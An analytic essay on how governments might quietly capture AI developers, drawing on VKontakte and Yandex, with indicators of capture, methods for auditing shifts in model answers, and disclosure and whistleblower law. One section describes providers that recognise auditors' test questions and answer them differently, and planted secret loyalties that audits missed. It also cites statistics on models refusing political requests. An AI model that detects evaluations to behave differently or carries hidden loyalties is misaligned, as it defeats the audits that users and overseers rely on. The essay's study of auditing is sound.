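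A Florida land case shows how a government can lower the price it pays an owner. Cato Institute's *480.00 Acres of Land v. United States*, a summary of a brief the think tank filed, says the federal government talked about expanding Everglades National Park for more than 30 years and induced the local authorities to tighten their zoning rules, which lowered the value of Gilbert Fornatora's property. When the government took the land, it paid him the lower price. Cato was arguing a case, so its account is not neutral, but the rule evidently did not protect Fornatora automatically.

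The rule also does little to raise the price of Anthropic's two control shares. Porcaro's discount exists because the founders chose to separate control from profits, not because the government lowered the share price.

The rule also does not help an owner who signs a sale agreement, as Gusinsky and the owners of Yandex did. A government that wanted an AI developer cheaply would therefore do better to pressure its owners into selling than to seize their shares and argue about the value in court.

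Even in a formal taking, a fall in price that the government did not cause would reduce the owners' compensation. Schneier and Sanders want the United States to nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if investors lose faith in them. They would turn the companies' research into something like the national laboratories and run their computing like a water or power utility, with oversight by Congress. That kind of market crash would also help a government with worse intentions, because the owners would be short of money and have few other buyers.

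### Where the Russian pattern breaks down

Employees of an AI developer can leave more easily than those of most companies, and their departure would do more damage. Yandex carried on without the engineers who left for Nebius, but its new owners mainly had to keep existing services running. A leading AI developer has to produce a better model every few months, so losing its best researchers would hurt it much sooner.

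Researchers who wanted to leave could join a competitor. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another. The Marginal Revolution post argues that the US government could not run nationalized developers effectively, and that foreigners make up a significant share of their best staff. Schneier and Sanders are less worried about losing staff. They would bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave, although those with the best outside offers would probably leave first.

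The threat of researchers resigning may not protect AI developers for long. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with less and less human help. If the plan works, a new owner could manage without many of the researchers whose departure would ruin the company today.

Suppliers are a second complication. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing capacity to Anthropic while competing with it, investing in it and buying its products. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that these suppliers could put their own needs first. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) notes that from early 2027 either side can end the SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice. Those contracts are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. A supplier that disliked the new owner, or wanted the chips back, could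 leave a captured developer unable to train its next model.

How much this matters depends on which government is involved. The suppliers are American companies, so the US government could press them to keep serving a developer it had taken over, or to cut off one that was resisting. If another government seized a local developer that ran on American chips or servers, the US might stop the supply, a problem Russia did not face with VKontakte.

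Anthropic is trying to depend less on its rivals through a program called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips and partners run dedicated data centers for it. The program makes Anthropic less vulnerable to Google or Amazon, but it also gives whoever runs Anthropic direct control of more computing capacity.

The leading developers are also too big for the Russian method of finding a friendly buyer. Half of Anthropic, at the valuation the company sought, would cost about 130 times what the buyers of Yandex paid, more than any circle of loyal businessmen could raise. The companies closest to being able to afford it are Anthropic's own suppliers, and most of the Anthropic shares they already hold carry no votes. But size doesn't protect a developer from a golden share or pressure on its trustees, so a government would probably try those before trying to arrange a sale.

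Finally, control of one developer would not give a government control of AI. VKontakte and Yandex each dominated a market, and their Russian users had few good alternatives. Customers who distrusted a captured AI developer could switch to a rival of nearly the same quality, or to one of the freely available models that Schneier and Sanders say are only a few months behind. A government that wanted to influence what most people hear from AI would have to take over several companies or impose the same condition on all of them. It could impose the condition through purchasing rules or licenses, without choosing who owns the companies.

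## How a takeover in progress can be detected

A captured AI developer could seem as normal to its customers as Yandex did after its sale. Outsiders would have to look for indicators, which are observable facts that are more likely during a capture than otherwise. Nearly all of these can also have innocent causes, and several become public only after control has passed.

### Ten indicators

The table lists ten indicators for an AI developer, most of them suggested by events at VKontakte and Yandex. One is the lapse of a warrant canary, a regularly renewed statement that a company has received no secret government orders. If the company stops renewing it, readers can guess that an order has arrived.

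| Indicator | Who can see it | How early | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in published counts of data demands | Anyone | Months after the demands, sometimes over a year | More users, or police learning how useful chat logs are |
| Lapsed warrant canary | Anyone who checks it | Up to one renewal period after the order | One routine secret order, or a cautious lawyer |
| Sale to a buyer with no record in the field | Investors and journalists | When the parties announce the deal | A rich investor entering a growing industry |
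| Holders hidden in undisclosed funds | Outsiders see only that names are missing | At the sale or later | Tax, privacy, ordinary fund structures |
| Bill proposed, then dropped after concessions | Anyone | Months or years before a transfer | Normal lobbying and compromise |
| Criminal case against a founder | Anyone, after a search or charge | Weeks or months before a sale | The founder broke the law |
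| Board or management seats for officials' relatives | Anyone | Usually after control has passed | The relative is qualified |
| Departures of senior staff | Colleagues first, then the press | From weeks before to months after | Better offers, exhaustion, a quarrel over strategy |
| Unexplained change in usage policy | Anyone who kept the old text | The same day, or never if the change is in a private contract | A new law, product or type of customer |
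| Unexplained change in model answers | Anyone who saved earlier answers | Days after the change | A routine update |

The most convincing indicators tend to come late. Vladimir Kiriyenko's appointment as head of VK left little doubt about who had influence there, but by then the shares had already changed hands. A withdrawn bill can give years of warning, but it is less convincing because legislatures everywhere drop bills after a compromise.

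### VKontakte on April 17, 2013

The day after investigators searched VKontakte's offices, anyone following the news could have spotted about four of these indicators. The police were investigating an assault on an officer, and the press had named Pavel Durov as the suspect. UCP, whose head sat on Rosneft's board, announced that it was buying 48% of the company. The Next Web's *Drama at Russia's Vkontakte* (2013) described UCP as operating in "various industries", so it had no obvious record in social networks. UCP's representative would not disclose any details of the deal, so outsiders had to guess whose money it was. *Novaya Gazeta* had accused Durov of secretly giving users' data to the FSB, and VKontakte published no counts of data demands to compare with the accusation.

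Observers disagreed about what this meant. Winning reported that bloggers thought Durov had become a "persona non grata", and that many expected the authorities to lock him up. Nick Robinson, an analyst at Renaissance Capital, thought UCP had probably been more willing than Mail.ru to meet the sellers' price. An online magazine quoted people inside the company who linked the events to a conflict among its shareholders. The bloggers were right that Durov was in trouble but wrong to expect his imprisonment, and Robinson's explanation fits the later evidence that the sellers had long wanted to cash out.

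Neither article mentioned that Durov's majority depended on Mail.ru, although the voting agreement had been public for eleven months. If he sold his shares to someone friendly to Mail.ru, that side could outvote UCP. Usmanov, Mail.ru's main shareholder, had said on television in late 2012 that he would soon reach his goals at VKontakte. Durov wrote on Twitter that he did not intend to sell, but he sold eight months later. The indicators gave a useful warning that day, but they pointed to UCP, and Mail.ru eventually became the owner.

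### Yandex on November 19, 2019

By the day after Yandex announced its settlement with the state, a lawmaker had withdrawn a hostile bill in return for concessions. The FSB had demanded encryption keys earlier that year. Both directors proposed for the Public Interest Foundation's seats worked for state institutions. Alexei Komissarov was a vice-rector of the presidential academy that trains officials, and Alexei Yakovitsky ran the investment arm of the state bank VTB. Neither was known to be an official's relative, but the seats served much the same purpose as appointing a relative would. A year earlier, according to Stanovaya, the newspaper Vedomosti had quoted a source as saying that "the process of taming Yandex is under way." However, Volozh faced no criminal case, and no mysterious buyer had appeared.

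On November 19, Kupriyanova listed almost all of the Foundation's powers correctly but concluded that the worst was over. She had heard Yandex's managers tell investors that government agencies had approved every change, and she took this as evidence of a constructive dialogue, though it was also evidence that Yandex could no longer change its own rules without the government's approval. Eight days later, Stanovaya pointed out that Komissarov was a close ally of Sergei Kiriyenko and already ran two of his favorite projects. That work predated the settlement, so an investor could probably have found out about it on November 19.

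Investors missed how much the Foundation's veto would matter if Yandex's owners ever had to sell, but they could hardly have predicted the invasion that forced the sale. The owners kept the company for more than four and a half years after the settlement, and its value peaked in 2021. Anyone who sold their shares in alarm in November 2019 would have missed most of the gains, even though they were right about the danger.

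Both tests are easy because most of the indicators come from these two companies. A harder test would include companies that showed the same indicators but stayed independent. Intel may be one, since its chief executive kept his job and the government got no board seat with its stake.

### Why one indicator is weak evidence

Suppose that a government is capturing 2% of technology firms at a given time, and that a certain indicator appears at 80% of those firms and 10% of the rest. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

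If 200 of 10,000 firms are being captured, and the indicator appears in 160 of those and in 980 of the other 9,800, then 1,140 firms show it and only 14% of them are being captured. The indicator raises the probability of capture from 2% to 14%, but an innocent explanation is still about six times as likely. Because captures are rare, even a modest false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real cases.

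A second indicator with the same rates, if independent of the first, would appear at 128 of the 160 captured firms and only 98 of the 980 others. The probability that a firm with both indicators has been captured is then 128 out of 226, or about 57%.

Real indicators are rarely independent, because one event can cause several of them. An ordinary merger can bring in an unfamiliar buyer, new directors, departing managers and a rewritten usage policy within a month. If half, rather than a tenth, of the innocent firms with the first indicator also show the second, then 490 innocent firms show both, and the probability of a takeover drops from 57% to 21%. The press can also make one indicator look like several by repeating the same story, as it did with the reports about Yandex's hidden buyers.

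Combining indicators therefore helps when they are unlikely to share an innocent cause. A criminal case against a founder and a change in how a model describes the president would together be stronger evidence of a takeover than a new owner and a new board. The absence of an indicator is also evidence against a takeover. With the same invented figures, a firm without the indicator has less than a 0.5% chance of being captured.

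### How to audit a model's answers

An auditor can check for a change in a model's answers without help from the developer, but has to start before the change happens. The auditor writes a fixed list of questions and asks them in the same words and order each time, starting a new chat for each round so that earlier conversations do not affect the answers. The order of the questions can also affect the answers. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked chatbots to score government actions from -5 to +5. Answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than answers from the same day, most likely because the order of the items changed overnight.

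The list of topics should include some that the government cares about and some that it does not. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used pineapple on pizza as a harmless control topic. If a model becomes more cautious about pizza as well as protests, its developer has probably made it more cautious in general.

The second step is to collect a baseline. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor needs to repeat the questions many times to learn how much the answers normally vary. The auditor also needs to save the answers in full, because companies retire old models. Nobody outside xAI, Elon Musk's company, can still question the earlier of the two versions of its chatbot Grok that Timoneda compared. The comparison was possible only because conversations with that version had been saved.

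Asking rival models the same questions on the same days helps to identify why a model's answers have changed. A major news event may shift the answers of every model that can search the web, whereas a change at one developer should affect only that developer's models.

Ordinary updates can also cause large shifts. To rule one out, the auditor has to record version names and release notes and compare the shift with those that earlier updates caused. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored how consistently models treated matched requests from opposite political sides. OpenAI's average score fell from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 43.0% for GPT-5.2, and was 57.2% for GPT-5.5. Nobody had taken over OpenAI, so a 20-point drop on a test like this is weak evidence of a takeover by itself.

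Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that can tell whether a shift is larger than chance. It works in four steps:

1. Ask each question several times before and after the suspected change.
2. Have a program turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Average the numbers for each batch and measure how similar the two averages are.
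4. Shuffle the answers to each question randomly between the two batches, measure the similarity again, and repeat this many times.

If almost none of the shuffled batches differ as much as the real ones, the model has probably changed. Kröger and Barkett tried this on models whose system prompts they had altered to favor a religion or a conspiracy theory. A system prompt is the hidden set of instructions a provider gives a model before the user's question. The test classified between 95% and 100% of the cases correctly, but it is so sensitive that even typing errors in the system prompt can trigger it. A person therefore has to read the answers to see whether the change was political.

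### What recent audits found

Vasilyev's audit illustrates what regular monitoring can detect. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, five chatbot setups from Anthropic, Google and Mistral judged 40 actions by American presidents and 15 imaginary reforms twice a day. Their judgments were mostly stable. Two setups disagreed on whether an action was good or bad in only about 4% of comparisons, and for most setups, scores differed less after 25 days than they did between that setup and another company's chatbot.

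Even so, Vasilyev found three changes that users would have had trouble noticing. When Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service, the chatbot's comments on presidential actions became almost three times as long, and its confidence fell by more than a point on a five-point scale. The main visible sign was a renamed menu option. On six days, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later knowledge cutoff than usual, wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less contested. Vasilyev checked all 475,020 ways of choosing six of the 29 days, and fewer than one in 10,000 gave as large a difference in comment length.

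The third change would have been the easiest to misread. On five days between September 15 and 21, Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral about all four administrations. The share of actions it scored as zero rose to 8% at one setting, from 0.3% on the other days before September 22, and to 14% from 2.5% at the other setting. Anthropic was waiting for an appeals court to rule on its blacklisting, which the court did on September 25, so a suspicious auditor could have concluded that the company was trying to please the government. But the change ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which makes a technical cause more likely, though Vasilyev does not know what the cause was.

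*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found abrupt changes in models' answers on three dates in the fall of 2024. One coincided with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the study found no clear reason for the other two.

Averages can also hide a change. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity before asking a question. Timoneda scored positions on abortion from 0 (most opposed) to 10 and counted refusals as 5. Grok's average hardly changed between February and July 2026, from 5.10 for Grok 3 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, it scored 9.2 on average, while Grok 4.3 scored between 3.9 and 4.7. The newer version had stopped agreeing with liberals but still agreed with conservatives. An auditor who asked the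 questions without stating a political identity could have missed this.

Timoneda could not tell whether xAI had intended the change. It fits Musk's public views, so the owner's politics would explain it without government pressure. The same is true of Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares it with Wikipedia. In one example, about an Ohio governor signing an abortion ban, Grokipedia begins its sentence by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", while Wikipedia reports only the signing. A public encyclopedia is easier to audit than a chatbot because every reader gets the same text.

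Other audits compare a model's answers across subjects instead of across dates. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about harmless political claims but only 18% of requests about the China-critical claims. Claude Opus 5 complied more often on the China-critical claims than on the harmless ones, so its refusals look like general caution about politics. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models often refused to help organize collective action, even when it was lawful and supported the government. When asked to classify the same requests, the models could tell political opinions from calls to action, so they probably didn't refuse out of confusion.

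*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that YandexGPT and its Russian rival GigaChat refused most often when asked about political figures born in Russia, and refused very often when asked in Russian. This is consistent with political pressure, but YandexGPT also refused a lot in Spanish, and some of the answers counted as refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the person. Showing whether Yandex's new owners made any difference would also require answers to the same questions from before the 2024 sale.

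A chatbot can respond differently in Russian and English without having a Russian owner. Timoneda cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Putin in Russian and 19% in English.

### Changes an audit would miss

A developer that wants to hide a change can try to recognize the auditor. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes dishonest providers that detect test questions and answer them with the model they advertised, or randomly mix answers from two models to make the difference harder to detect. An auditor who asks the same 55 questions every day is easy to recognize. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends questions that look like ordinary use. But the more an auditor varies the questions, the harder it is to compare the answers with the baseline. One compromise is to publish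 some questions, keep others secret, and spread them over many accounts.

Tests can now detect fairly well when a provider replaces only some of a model's answers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 services that provided the model they advertised, and its method met its target for false alarms on all of them. The method could also detect a provider that replaced 10% of the answers, using a few hundred requests that cost cents. But the auditor has to run a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which is possible with models whose weights anyone can download but not with Claude or ChatGPT.

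This kind of test would also miss a takeover in which the new owners retrained the model and openly released it as the next version, because it only checks whether a service provides the model it advertises.

A change that affects only a few people is harder still to find. A model might behave differently only with users in one city, or only when asked about a particular minister. An audit that never tests those conditions will miss the change, just as auditors missed most of the secret loyalties that researchers had planted in test models. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a model is unchanged, although it makes a broad, clumsy change unlikely.

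### What companies may publish about data demands

Testing a model's answers cannot show who reads users' conversations, so outsiders depend on developers' own reports for that. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2024 gives 13 requests for the content of conversations and 71 requests of all kinds. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported 75 and 309. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page gives 146 and 794, both about eleven times the figures for the second half of 2024.

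The huge jump in requests to OpenAI for user data probably does not mean a takeover is under way. ChatGPT gained many users, and police learned that people confide in it. The share of requests that OpenAI granted is a better sign of its independence, and it fell from 76% in late 2024 to 68% in late 2025. A developer whose new owners obeyed the government would more likely grant a growing share.

These figures leave out the most important demands, the secret national security ones, which American companies can report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's entry for late 2025 is "0-249", so the true number could have gone from none to 249 without changing the report. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* gives a range of 0 to 99, a year late, so the edition covering the second half of 2025 has national security figures for 2024. Anthropic received no ordinary requests in the first half of 2025,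 and two for content and 20 for other account data in the second half. In late July 2026, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* had no figures for that year.

Another weakness of counting requests is that a single order for permanent access to everyone's conversations would count as one request. A Russian law gave the FSB that kind of access to taxi data.

Courts can also keep individual cases secret. A warrant the FBI served on xAI was sealed, so outsiders could not see which law it relied on, according to Stanford CIS (2026), a center for internet law. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it hands over conversations, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas, which are generally easier to get. OpenAI's reports were only one page long (Stanford CIS, 2025).

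A company can try to get around gag orders by publishing a warrant canary, a statement that it has received no such orders, and removing the statement if one arrives. The Intercept (2015) announced that its parent company had published a canary, along with free software for making others. Sayari, a data company, renews its *Warrant Canary* (2026) every quarter and warns readers that a missing or altered line may be significant. The method suits small companies that have never received a gag order. A large AI developer is likely to receive one eventually, for ordinary reasons, and after that its canary can give no further warning.

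### What the law reveals about owners

American securities law generally gives a listed company four business days to report that control has changed or that a director or top executive has left. An investor who acquires more than 5% of its voting shares must usually disclose it within five business days. Privately held developers have no such duties. The name in a filing may also be only the first layer of ownership, as Alexander Kalin's stake in Yandex showed.

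Ownership registers could reveal who is behind a company's named owner, but governments have made them less useful to the public. In November 2022 the EU's highest court ended general public access to them on privacy grounds. A 2021 US law required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, though not to the public. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from this requirement.

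Secrecy rules also bar companies from including classified information in documents they file with the American securities regulator. If the government classified an agreement to hand over a developer's model weights, shareholders might learn nothing about it from the annual report.

Government disclosure would help people detect a takeover when the government is the buyer. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reported that a Senate panel wanted an oversight board for the Pentagon's shareholdings and regular briefings about them. Briefings might inform only lawmakers, but a lawmaker from the opposing party has good reason to ask questions in public.

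### Whistleblowers

Employees would probably be the first to know about a quiet takeover. They can notice a new instruction in the training data or a visitor from a security agency long before either has any public effect. But speaking up can be expensive. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

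The United States has no single whistleblower law, and most protections for private employees cover only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. This is a serious gap because much of a takeover can be legal. Selling a company to an investor friendly to the government is legal, and so, in most cases, is training a model to flatter a minister. According to Sayidali and colleagues, California's SB 53 protects AI employees who warn of a danger only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A political takeover would rarely meet that threshold.

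Senator Chuck Grassley's May 2025 bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill that also covered contractors. An employee could plausibly argue that a secret loyalty in a widely used model is such a danger, though no court has considered the question. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced another proposal in October, to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees. It would cover most businesses, including AI developers.

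These proposals would work better against a reckless company than against a government. They are mainly meant for employees who report a company to officials, and in a takeover the officials may be behind it. An employee could instead go to Congress or to a state attorney general from another party. Going to a journalist is riskier, and an employee who gave a journalist classified information could be prosecuted however serious the danger was.
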